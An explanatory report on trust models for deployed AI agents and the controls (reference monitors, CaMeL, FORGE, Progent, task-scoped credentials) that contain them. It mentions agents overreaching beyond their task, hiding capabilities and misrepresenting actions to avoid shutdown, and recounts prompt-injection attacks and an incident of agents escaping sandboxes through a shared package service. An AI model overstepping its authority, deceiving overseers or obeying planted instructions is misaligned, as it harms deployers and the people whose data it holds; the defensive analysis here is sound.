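# Tools, employees or adversaries: trust models for deployed AI agents

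## What it means to trust an AI agent as a tool, an employee or an adversary

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can act as well as answer. A chatbot can draft a reply to a supplier for a person to send, while an agent can also look up the supplier's record, send the reply and pay the bill. Companies, public bodies and AI laboratories now give agents access to mailboxes, code, customer records and payment services. Anyone who grants that access has a trust model, which is a set of assumptions, often unstated, about how the agent may fail and what can be relied on to stop the failure.

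Three trust models are in wide use. Under the tool model, the deployer treats the agent as software and relies on external limits to restrict what it can access and do. Under the employee model, the deployer treats the agent like a junior employee, with an identity, a role, a supervisor and autonomy that grows over time. Under the adversary model, the deployer plans for the possibility that the agent will act against the organisation, either of its own accord or because an outsider has hijacked it.

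### The parts of an agent

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, but a common working description is a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. This description appears in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. The parts of such a system often belong to different organisations.

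The AI model reads text and produces text, including requests to use a tool. On its own, it cannot access a bank account. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and working environment. If the harness runs on an employee's laptop and the model runs on a provider's servers, the harness may send prompts, retrieved documents and tool results to the provider. Tools are the actions the model can request, such as searching support tickets, editing a record or sending an email. Credentials are the keys, tokens and passwords that let other systems accept those requests.

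Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice. The harness sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a tool call to open the invoice, and the harness runs the call and adds the invoice's text to the model's input. The model retrieves the matching purchase order in the same way and eventually calls the payment tool to send the money. The payment system checks the credential, finds it valid and pays.

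That last check did not cover the reason for the payment. A credential identifies the program making the request and the account it may use. It does not show whether anyone in the organisation wanted this action as part of this task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security published in August, rests largely on the distinction between holding a working credential and having authority for the task. The distinction also applies to tools. A connection to a ticketing service may let an agent search tickets, change them, message customers and administer the service, even if the company wanted it only to search.

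Access can allow more than its holder is authorized to do, a problem that predates AI. A clerk with a company card can buy a holiday with it, and employers mostly rely on the clerk's judgment not to. The problem seldom matters with ordinary software, which does only what its developers wrote. An AI agent, like the clerk, can find new uses for its access, but nobody can rely on it to distinguish permitted uses from forbidden ones.

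### The invoice and the lapsing subscription

OpenAI gives the example of an employee, a conventional program and an agent that each process an approved invoice, but in different ways. The employee compares the invoice with the purchase order and the vendor's record, notices unusual details, and decides whether to proceed or ask someone senior. The program applies fixed validation and payment rules, and stops when an input falls outside them. The agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses among its tools, and adapts when some information is missing.

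A document-signing subscription that invoice processing depends on is about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewing it would be a new commitment and escalates the decision. The program stops because renewal is outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewal supports its task and try to pay.

That payment might pass every technical check. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount under the transaction limit. But renewal means signing a contract, which has legal consequences, and the organisation asked the agent only to process invoices.

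An actor makes this mistake only if it can see the renewal as a means to its goal and fails to see that the decision belongs to someone else. The program cannot connect the renewal to its goal. The employee can, but also knows roughly where the job ends. The agent can make the same connection but lacks the employee's dependable sense of where to stop, and it works at software speed.

The example is hypothetical and idealises the employee. Real employees do sign things they should not, a badly written program can renew a subscription every year, and many agents would stop and ask. OpenAI claims only that the agent "may" pay. Still, the example shows why controls made for employees and programs suit agents badly. A role-based approval policy works for an employee who recognises when it applies, and fixed validation rules work for a program that cannot find a way around them. OpenAI recommends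 giving the agent task-scoped authority, meaning permission that covers one task for a limited time and nothing else the credential could reach, together with an approval step that the agent does not control. The agent can then pay routine invoices, but a new contract needs a person's approval.

### Three trust models, four questions

The three trust models differ in what failure the deployer expects, what the deployer relies on, and therefore which controls the deployer uses. They differ much less in who is accountable for the result. The controls often include a sandbox, which is a closed-off environment where a program can run without reaching anything outside it, and least privilege, which means giving a component only the permissions its task needs.

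| | Tool model | Employee model | Adversary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure the deployer expects | Faults, bad inputs and excessive access, as with other software | Honest mistakes, misread instructions, steps beyond the role | Harmful acts by an agent with legitimate access, which may try to hide them |
| What the deployer relies on | Limits that hold whatever the AI model decides | The agent's judgement within its role, a supervisor's review and a record of past work | Containment and monitoring that still work when the agent tries to defeat them |
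| Controls that follow | Sandboxes, least privilege, a policy check before each action | A distinct identity, permissions by role, approval for larger decisions, autonomy in stages | Independent monitoring, power to block and revoke, tamper-proof logs, simulated attacks |
| Who answers for the result | The organisation, through the owner of the system | The organisation, through the agent's supervisor | The organisation, through whoever granted access and the security staff who watch the agent |

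The tool, employee and adversary models all allow for logs and restricted permissions, and a deployer can apply one model to an agent's errors and another to its possible hijacking. The models differ in when the deployer stops checking. A manager who holds the employee model will eventually let a reliable agent work with less review. Under the adversary model, a clean record is weaker evidence that the agent can be trusted, since an agent that meant harm would have a reason to behave well until it had more access. The record also matters less under the tool model, because the limits are supposed to hold whether or not the agent is reliable.

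Regulators and vendors mostly agree on who is responsible for an AI agent. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, makes a business responsible for an agent in the same way as for an employee, even when another company designed or supplied it. Breaches of consumer law can cost up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The rule concerns liability, so a firm can accept it and still confine the agent like any other program. OpenAI also leaves responsibility for the outcome with whoever deployed the agent. The Frontier Model Forum divides the work of securing agents among developers, deployers, tool providers and users. That division is reasonable, but it gives an injured customer little help in deciding whom to sue.

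Inside an organisation, the label can still change who feels responsible. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 human resources and finance managers and then ran an experiment. They asked managers to review the same five documents, with errors built in, and told them that the drafts came from an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. Across the whole sample, however, the label made no statistically significant difference on any of the main outcomes.

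The label did make a difference among the 23% of surveyed managers whose firms already listed AI agents on organisational or workflow charts. When these managers believed that an "AI employee" had written the drafts, they caught 16% fewer errors than with the "AI tool" label and asked for additional review 44% more often. They also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI system. An AI system cannot lose a bonus or a job, so nobody would face consequences for the share of responsibility they passed to it.

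These figures come from a preliminary draft and cover only the subgroup at firms that put AI agents on their org charts. Those firms differ from others in size, industry and enthusiasm for AI. BCG's summary of a magazine version, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues' *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), gives the fall in error-catching as 18% but omits that it applies only to those firms, which makes the effect seem far more general than the draft supports.

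### Who speaks in which terms

The comparison of AI agents to employees comes mainly from executives and companies that sell agents. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said of agents at the CES trade show in January 2025 that companies would "onboard them just like you onboard an employee". Dern (2025), in *AI Agents*, an article for the identity-security firm Oasis Security, responded to this remark by asking whether agents belong in the personnel database, with job codes, or among the automated workloads that security teams already manage. She concluded that agents are not employees and need their own governance. That conclusion serves the commercial interests of an identity-security firm, but it may well be right.

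In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched Frontier, a platform on which customers could "hire AI coworkers", give them onboarding and feedback, and assign each an identity with explicit permissions. Six months later OpenAI warned in its security guide against treating agent identities as equivalent to workforce identities. The two positions are compatible in principle, since both call for a separate identity and clear limits. But managers who are told they are hiring a coworker are unlikely to think of the agent as a software workload with a short-lived token.

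By contrast, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems" that face many of the same threats as other computers, and recommends that organisations secure them within existing frameworks. Government cyber agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, wrote it jointly. The paper adds that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents. Even so, it recommends giving agents more independence in stages, as an employer would with a new recruit.

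Security teams increasingly talk about insider threats, the risk of harm from someone who already has legitimate access. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) applies the idea to agents inside Google, comparing an untrusted agent to a rogue employee who can already get into the office. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) presents this as a move away from thinking of agents as software tools. Yet Shah and Flynn also compare their system to a driving instructor with dual controls, who trusts the student but keeps a foot near the brake. By October, *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) was using the language of insiders to report on commercial security products.

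In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), combines all three views. He asks companies to treat AI models as insider risks, arguing that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. He borrows the remedies partly from how companies manage powerful people inside them (establish identity, limit privileges, log activity) and partly from a 1970s computer security principle that a program must not be able to tamper with the mechanism that enforces its permissions. He sets aside whether the models are malicious.

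### Three kinds of failure

That question is harder to set aside when judging which trust model fits, because agents can do the same damage for quite different reasons.

Outsiders can hijack an agent, mainly through prompt injection, in which they place text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. This works because the agent doesn't firmly separate its instructions from the data it handles. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, hidden text in an email from an unknown sender causes the recipient's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. Attackers can also corrupt an agent's stored memory or compromise one of its tools.

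An agent can also overreach or make a mistake while doing a legitimate task. The lapsing subscription is one example, and an agent that misreads an ambiguous request and deletes the wrong files is another. No attacker is involved, and the agent is trying to do roughly what its user wanted. Shah and Flynn reviewed flagged events from coding agents and attributed most of them to misinterpretation or overeagerness.

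Finally, an agent can knowingly break a rule. People who worry about misalignment, a model's pursuit of something other than what its developer or user intended, usually have this failure in mind. Evidence that an agent knew it was breaking a rule can be that the rule was in its instructions, that its written reasoning mentions the rule before it acts, or that it conceals the step afterwards. Using this evidence doesn't require a theory of machine consciousness. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their capabilities, and that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down.

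Overreach is hard to distinguish from rule-breaking. The agencies imagine an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require a reboot. The agent has exploited a loophole in a badly specified goal if nobody mentioned updates, but it has done something worse and broken a rule if it was told to leave them on. The system's settings would look identical in both cases. The term "misaligned" adds to the confusion. The Frontier Model Forum applies it to an action even when a prompt injection caused it, so an incident report that uses the word may be describing an attack.

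The agent might have made the subscription payment because it inferred that renewal was part of the job, because it followed hidden text in a supplier's invoice, or in disregard of an explicit instruction to sign nothing. An approval step outside the agent's control would stop the payment in all three cases, but the repairs afterwards are very different. In the first case, the company needs to narrow the task. In the second, it needs to find out what else the agent read. In the third, it needs to recheck work that the agent reported as finished.

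## Agents as tools: limits enforced outside the model

Under the tool model, every action an agent takes must pass checks that the agent does not control. The deployer assumes that the AI model may request any action, and relies on other software to allow or block each request.

### One customer case, four checks

OpenAI's security guide gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Suppose a support worker asks it to deal with a complaint about a late refund. The agent needs the complaint, the customer's record and a way to draft a reply. It will read whatever the customer wrote, which could include text meant to redirect it.

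The model first requests an action, such as opening the customer's record. Its training and instructions may lead it to ignore a planted instruction or to ask when something looks odd, which prevents many problems in practice. Under the tool trust model, this behavior does not count as a limit, because sufficiently persuasive text can change what the model requests.

The request then goes to a reference monitor, which checks every requested action against a policy before it happens. The policy might allow the agent only to read the record attached to this case and draft one email to the address on file. The monitor would then refuse a request to export the whole customer table, regardless of why the model made it. But a simple monitor checks only the name of the tool and the values passed to it, so it would allow a draft to the right customer even if the draft promised a refund the company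 does not owe. The monitor also can't check actions that bypass it. For example, a script written by the agent might open a network connection directly.

A sandbox and its network rules limit the files, processes and destinations available to anything the agent runs, so a script cannot reach an unknown server. But because these rules work on low-level operations, a proper reply is hard to distinguish from a leak if both leave through the company's mail server. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that once a sandbox's rules permit email, an injected prompt can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

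Finally, the customer database or mail service runs its own check on the request. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests a design in which the service validates the agent's credential and then checks whether the task permits this action on this resource. For comparison, the researchers also issued a broad token with a valid signature, an expiry time and a named task, but no restriction on actions or resources. A service that checked only whether such a token was genuine would accept requests outside the task. The second check catches requests that bypassed the monitor, but it cannot catch a permitted action taken for a bad reason. It also depends on a list of permitted actions and resources for each task, which the researchers wrote by hand.

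Even if all four checks work, the agent has still read the sensitive record, and OpenAI points out that requiring approval for the email does not prevent disclosure by another permitted path. It advises deployers to limit what the agent can read as well as what it can send, and to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. It also distinguishes enforced controls from advisory ones. A second AI model that reviews drafts and recommends escalation is useful, but it should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

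### The principles behind the checks

Least privilege and complete mediation go back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The customer-case agent breaches least privilege if its credential opens every customer's record. Complete mediation means that every request passes through the check, so it fails if a script can reach the database directly.

Organisations applied the principle of least privilege poorly long before they had agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more privilege than they needed. Surplus permissions survive partly because most of them go unused, but an agent may find a use for them.

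A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. For an agent, it includes the operating system, the sandbox, the reference monitor and the policy, but not the AI model. A fault in any of the trusted parts can undo the protection, so designers try to keep the base small.

Information-flow control governs where data may go after an agent has been given permission to read it. The system labels each piece of data with its source or sensitivity, carries the labels along as a program uses the data, and checks them before anything leaves. In conventional software, the system can follow a value from one variable to another. But a language model mixes everything in its input, so the system has to assume that any output depends on all of it. After the model has read a few documents, every output carries all of their labels, and the labels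 no longer distinguish one output from another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, three American universities and elsewhere, treats this "label explosion" as an unsolved problem.

### A monitor that follows the data

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a reference monitor called FORGE that takes account of where an action came from. It records messages, tool calls and results as a graph, linking each event to the earlier events it may have depended on. Deployers write policies in Datalog, a logic language first developed for querying databases. One rule reads:

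`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

FORGE blocks an action that sends something outside, was influenced by untrusted material and depends on sensitive data. The "untrusted" and "sensitive" labels pass from event to event. If an agent reads a supplier's document, then a confidential file, and then tries to email an outsider, FORGE traces the email back through the linked events to both sources and blocks it.

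In a small test, Palumbo and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a document that contained planted instructions. When its only defence was a prompt instruction not to leak data, the agent sent out top-secret material in all five trials. With FORGE, it sent out none in five trials and still completed a harmless version of the task every time.

They then translated the written rules of a simulated airline and a simulated retailer into Datalog, and ran three leading models with and without enforcement. With enforcement, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. The gains came in cases where FORGE had blocked an action and returned the reason, which let the agent correct itself and continue. One of the three models did slightly worse on the airline tasks, but on this evidence a hard limit need not make an agent less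 useful.

Enforcement left the agent completing far fewer tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which some of the material the agent reads contains malicious instructions. When the only safeguard was a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results, the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks and attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time. A strict information-flow policy reduced the attack success rate to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of tasks. Under a more permissive policy, which checked whether the user had asked for an effect and where its target came from, attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks.

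The airline's rules were written before any customer called and applied to every task, but in AgentDojo the proper limits vary with each request. The strict policy blocks consequential actions once the agent has read anything untrusted. This would rule out a lot of office work, which consists of reading what other people have sent and acting on it.

The Datalog rule above would make FORGE refuse every reply from the customer-case agent, because each reply goes to an outsider, draws on the customer's untrusted message and uses a private record. The company needs a more specific rule that lets the agent use a record only in a reply to the customer the record is about.

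### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading anything

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, which instead changes how the agent itself works. It turns the user's request into code in a restricted form of Python, and a custom interpreter runs that code while tracking where each piece of data came from. Because the interpreter enforces the policy without needing an AI model to recognise an attack, the Frontier Model Forum describes CaMeL's guarantees as deterministic rather than probabilistic.

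CaMeL divides the work between two language models, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes the program without seeing any untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content and converts it into a constrained form, such as a name or date.

In the late refund example, the privileged model would see only the support worker's request. It might write a program that fetches the complaint, has the quarantined model extract the order number, looks up the order, and drafts a reply to the address in the customer's record. If the complaint contains an instruction to send the record somewhere else, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot add a step to the program. The instruction might still make the quarantined model return the wrong order number, so the interpreter labels the number as coming from the complaint and checks before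 each tool call whether the policy accepts a value from that source.

These limits also leave some ordinary work unfinished. In tests on AgentDojo reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. It completed 59 with SecureClaw, the researchers' own system, and 59 with Progent, another rival. The size of the gap deserves some caution because the researchers had a competing design to promote and had to adapt CaMeL's code to their set-up. Still, CaMeL does seem to reduce the number of tasks completed. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of five models.

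One cause is that, by design, the program is written before the agent has read anything. It cannot easily carry out a request such as "do what Alice's email asks", because the steps are in the email.

CaMeL also has gaps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, describes two found by Garby and colleagues. One is that a value can keep its trusted label even though an untrusted condition determined it. The other is that when the system retries after a refusal, the pattern of failures can leak information. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) offers a formally verified interpreter instead, tested so far on AgentDojo's banking tasks. *CaMeLoT* adds rules about a whole run, which CaMeL cannot naturally express because it checks each tool call separately. One such rule might require every case the agent opens to end in a reply or a handover.

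*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents normally look at the screen before every click, so writing a plan in advance seems especially hard. In CaMeL-NOVA, the paper's successor to CaMeL, the planner writes branches for foreseeable situations, such as a cookie banner or a page that fails to load. Its plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

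CaMeL-NOVA kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, when a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt, the figure was 28%. Results depended mainly on the quality of the planning model, so the performance loss may shrink as models improve.

CaMeL-NOVA prevents an attacker from adding steps to the plan, but false information on the screen can still make the agent take the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and it got past the extra checks they tried. CaMeL's labels help little here. A policy can restrict who receives an email, but a click has no fixed meaning until something interprets the screen.

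### The model as an untrusted process

An operating system runs programs without establishing whether they are sound, faulty or malicious, and controls which files and network connections each one can use. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that deployers should treat the AI model the same way, and supports this with an analysis of eleven real attacks. This approach makes no assumption about why a model requests a forbidden action, so the same limit covers manipulation, error and misaligned aims. The model may also attack the trusted computing base, so every interface it can reach must withstand hostile use, just as an operating system's kernel must handle any request from a hostile program.

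This approach suits a company that cannot tell which failure to expect, because the company can stop its agent exporting the customer table without knowing whether the agent is honest. The paper accepts that better-behaved models reduce the burden on other defences, but argues against relying on behaviour alone, because attackers have repeatedly found inputs that defeat trained defences. An explicit policy also lets people read the rule behind a refusal and analyse the policy before deployment. If they narrow what it permits, everything it used to forbid stays forbidden.

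One objection is that a capable enough agent will find a way through the boundary. The paper discusses the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had placed the agents in separate sandboxes and disabled some of the models' own safeguards for an evaluation. The sandboxes shared a service for downloading software packages, which the agents used to communicate with one another and to make internet requests that the network rules should have blocked.

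The paper replies that the boundary was incomplete. The package service made unauthorised requests on the agents' behalf, which is a failure of complete mediation, and it gave them far more network access than downloading packages required. That diagnosis seems right, but it makes the position hard to refute, since any escape can count as proof that somebody built the boundary badly. A deployer still has to judge whether it can do better than OpenAI did, and the paper concedes that building and validating such a boundary is difficult, particularly around large, general-purpose services.

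A limit that applies regardless of an action's cause doesn't check the action's quality either. If the customer-case agent is allowed to draft replies, the reference monitor will let through a rude or incorrect one. The paper leaves hallucination and deception within the model outside its scope, so a deployer concerned about them needs another control.

### Writing a policy for an open-ended task

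The developer of an Android app knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs. Agents have no equivalent, because users type their requests in ordinary language and the requests may change as the work goes on. "Sort out this complaint" might require looking at one order, issuing a refund, or messaging the warehouse. Something has to turn such a request into rules that a monitor can enforce.

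Much of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* is about why these limits are hard to enforce. Policies use words such as "sensitive" and "harmful", but their meaning depends on context and formal policy languages cannot capture it. An agent's possible actions are also unlimited, because it can combine tools and visit arbitrary web addresses. Finally, a rule may be written in terms that the system enforcing it does not use. For example, a company's rules may be about customers and refunds, but an operating system controls access to files and network connections.

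If another AI model writes the policy, a language model becomes part of the trusted computing base, and its mistakes weaken limits that were supposed to hold regardless of what a model does. Palumbo and colleagues allow a model to translate written rules into Datalog, but warn that it may omit or invent a clause, so the translation needs to be validated before use. They also require the policy to be fixed before the agent starts. FORGE guarantees only that the agent obeys that policy, so it doesn't prevent harmful actions that the policy permits.

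Vague requests also make agents easier to hijack. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had left open. Planted instructions worked on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent in 87.5% of cases when the user had left the choice of action to a document. They worked in 63.9% and 43.3% of cases in the two groups of tasks where the user had named the action.

### Permissions that change with the task

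Several groups have tried to derive permissions from each request. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model to predict from a task description which of 15 permissions the task needs. The system issues credentials for only those permissions before the agent starts. Compared with granting every permission, limits based on the employee's department reduced severity-weighted exposure by 27.9%, and adding the prediction raised the reduction to 84.4%.

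But 21% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed, more than double the 10% limit Noyan had set in advance for real use. The exposure measure also counts permissions removed by mistake as improvements. The data came from an invented company. A poisoned task description would lead the model to grant too many permissions.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that revises an agent's permissions while the agent works. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email from Alice. Progent uses a language model to write the first policy, which allows the agent only to find that email. Alice's email asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the office chat system, so the language model proposes rules that allow the agent to read those emails and post the summary. A conventional logic program then checks whether the new policy allows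 anything the old one did not. Progent automatically applies a policy that only narrows the permissions, but someone has to approve one that expands them.

Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In that test, Shi and colleagues approved every policy expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer had little to do. Ma and colleagues tested Progent separately and found that it lowered task completion by at most 7 percentage points, a much better trade-off than CaMeL's.

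The logic program cannot determine whether an expansion of permissions is justified. Alice's list and an attacker's instruction both reach the agent as text in an email, and either may require a new permission. Progent guarantees that permissions never grow without approval, but whoever gives that approval must still make the hardest decisions.

*Trident* (2026) tries to settle more of the question in advance. Its example is a payment whose recipient is named only in an email. Before the agent reads any data, a language model selects rule templates from an approved library. The model can tighten a template, for instance by lowering a spending cap, but it cannot loosen one or write a new one. The email can later supply the recipient's name but cannot change the form of the rule. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) adds that what data can influence should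 depend on its source. A document might supply the text of a message but not determine who receives it.

Temporary permissions suit one-off jobs better than recurring ones. The Frontier Model Forum lists them as an open research question, partly because much of an agent's value lies in recurring work, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day. An agent that loses its access after each update must get it back the next day.

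### Permitted actions that combine

A policy can judge each action correctly and still allow a harmful sequence of actions. OpenAI warns that an agent that has access to sensitive data and can send external messages can disclose that data, and that a command line with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls. It recommends testing tools in combination as well as individually.

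Parkinson and colleagues propose limits on combinations. In their example, a coding assistant's GitHub token gives it about 40 tools in every repository the user can reach, and 16 of those tools can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. In a reported attack, malicious text in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private code and publish it.

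Under this scheme, the agent holds a small set of permissions and leases more for a limited time. A session that has handled both untrusted text and private data may not then write anywhere public. The ban outlasts the lease on the private data because the data stays in the model's input. It would also block a developer with a legitimate reason to move private code into a public project, unless the owner approved an exception. The scheme is a proposal with a worked simulation, and nobody has yet measured how many real tasks it would stop.

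The customer-case agent would need such an exception for every reply. Suppose the company grants one on condition that replies go only to the address on file, but also lets the agent correct contact details because customers often request it. A message in the complaint could then lead the agent to change the address and send a reply containing details from the record to the new one. Both actions comply with the policy. The company could prevent this by allowing replies only to addresses that were on file when the task began, but it would have to anticipate the problem to write that rule.

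## Agents as employees: identity, delegated authority and responsibility

A company can't list in advance every harmful combination of permitted actions, so it tells a new clerk the main rules and relies on the clerk to notice when something the rules don't mention is wrong. Under the employee model, the deployer relies on an AI agent in a similar way and borrows the procedures that make this reasonable with people. Somebody approves the agent's appointment and supervises its work, and the agent's access depends on its role and ends when the job does.

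### From registration to removal

Companies that sell login systems for staff now sell much of this procedure for agents. Microsoft advertises Entra Agent ID as a way to manage agents' identities and access "just as you do for employees". In *Manage AI agents*, the documentation for a rival service, Okta promises to make agents "a managed part of your digital workforce". Suppose the company with the customer-case agent puts it through such a process.

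The company first enters the agent in a register. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners recommend making each agent a distinct principal (a person or system that other systems can identify and grant permissions to) with its own cryptographic keys. If three agents shared one key, nobody could tell which of them had opened a record. The agencies also advise regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on it.

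Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* recommends registering agents before deploying them. But an employee can give an outside agent access to a company account by clicking "allow", without sharing a password, so the agent can start work before anyone in charge knows about it. Okta offers a browser plug-in that monitors for these grants so that the company can cancel them or register the agent afterwards.

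The agent then needs a responsible person, and Microsoft divides that job into three roles. A sponsor, usually from the business side, is accountable for the agent's purpose, decides whether the company still needs it, and may judge during an incident whether its behaviour was expected. An owner handles its settings and credentials. A manager has the agent as a direct report and can request access for it, but cannot change or delete it. Only the sponsor is required. Okta has one role, the owner, who certifies the agent's intended use and approves its access needs. Yet Okta's *Add AI agents manually* lists owners as optional and recommends at least two.

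Requiring every agent to have a sponsor may not ensure supervision, because a company can meet the requirement without anyone having agreed to watch the agent. Microsoft lets a company name a group as sponsor, which gives every member a sponsor's rights. If a user creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, that user normally becomes the sponsor automatically.

The next step is to give the agent a role, which is a bundle of permissions. A support role, for example, might cover reading customer records and drafting email. Microsoft starts agents with limited permissions, some inherited from the template, or "blueprint", used to create them. The agent, its owner or its sponsor can then request a further bundle. Okta doubts that roles suit agents at all. It argues that roles work for people because their duties change slowly, whereas an agent needs permission for particular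 actions on particular resources, and those permissions change with each task. A role broad enough for all of the agent's tasks gives it too much access for any one of them. Okta sells the employee-style procedure itself, but its objection favours the task-scoped permissions of the tool model.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners call the next stage graduated autonomy. The customer-case agent might begin by drafting replies for a person to send, and later answer delivery questions by itself. If that went well, the company might let it issue small refunds. The agencies advise organisations to keep evaluating the agent, to widen or withdraw its autonomy according to the results, and to lower its trust score when it behaves anomalously. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which limits how much autonomy an agent could gain.

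OpenAI describes promotion a little differently in its security guide, suggesting that teams consider expanding an agent's capabilities as they gain evidence that the limits around it are effective. Unlike a record of the agent's good conduct, this evidence would keep much of its value if the agent's behaviour changed, because it concerns the company's controls.

Of the procedures designed for employees, those for removing access carry over best to agents. In Microsoft's system, an agent's extra access can expire on a set date. The agent's sponsor is warned beforehand and can let the access lapse or request an extension, which needs fresh approval. If the sponsor leaves the company, sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager, who may know nothing about the agent. These arrangements matter because, as Microsoft warns, inactive agents can keep their access long after their purpose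 has ended. An idle agent may cost almost nothing, so it can go unnoticed for longer than an idle employee, who still draws a salary.

### How authority passes from a person to an agent

When a supervisor hands a clerk a file, everyone involved understands roughly what the clerk may now do. Computer systems need those permissions stated explicitly. OpenAI's guide sets out a sequence that the customer-case agent could follow.

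A support worker signs in and asks the agent to handle a complaint about a late refund. The company's systems create a task token, a digital record that ties the task to the worker and to the particular running copy of the agent. The token can also state the task's purpose and scope. Here the scope would be reading one customer's record and drafting one reply.

When the agent needs the record, the harness exchanges the task token at a credential service for a short-lived credential that works only for reading that record in the customer database. To draft the email, the harness makes a second exchange for a credential that only the mail service will accept. The credential service can refuse either exchange, so a request for the whole customer table can fail before it reaches the database. OpenAI also recommends keeping long-lived credentials out of the model's input, because planted text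 might lead the model to repeat them.

The temporary authority expires when the task ends. If the complaint turns out to justify a refund that the worker had not mentioned, the system should pause and ask for a new decision. OpenAI warns against silently broadening access and against making legitimate work so awkward that users bypass the controls.

This does not determine whose permissions the agent uses. Microsoft distinguishes an agent that acts on behalf of a signed-in user from one that has its own user account. For scheduled tasks and background processing, where no user is present, Microsoft suggests that the agent use its own identity and assigned permissions.

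An agent with its own permissions can become a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with fewer permissions manipulates into misusing its access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to a company's file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch on all machines and clean up the firewall logs. The insider isn't in the privileged IT group and couldn't delete the logs directly, but the agent deletes them because its own permissions allow it.

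Okta recommends checking every request against both the agent's permissions and those of the person who delegated the task. Adding the limits in OpenAI's task token gives a simple rule. If *A* is the set of actions open to the agent, *U* the set open to the user and *T* the set the task allows, the agent may perform only the actions in

*A* ∩ *U* ∩ *T*.

The system refuses to delete the firewall logs because that action is in *A* but not in *U*. A scheduled job that runs overnight has no user, so the rule reduces to *A* ∩ *T*. The agent's own permissions therefore matter most when nobody is at work to notice how it uses them.

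OpenAI wants the audit record to connect the person who started the work to the running agent, the task, the action and its effect, so that investigators can establish under whose authority the agent acted. For the refund complaint, the record would identify the support worker, the copy of the agent and the case, then show that the agent created a draft to a given address and that the mail service stored it. The effect is easy to leave out of the record, but without it investigators cannot tell whether the action succeeded or a control blocked it.

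Existing products do not always supply the whole chain. Agents that have user accounts appear as ordinary users in the activity logs of Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach Microsoft's services. Microsoft tells administrators to combine these logs with separate sign-in records to identify which users are agents. This extra step is usually a nuisance, but it becomes a more serious problem during an incident.

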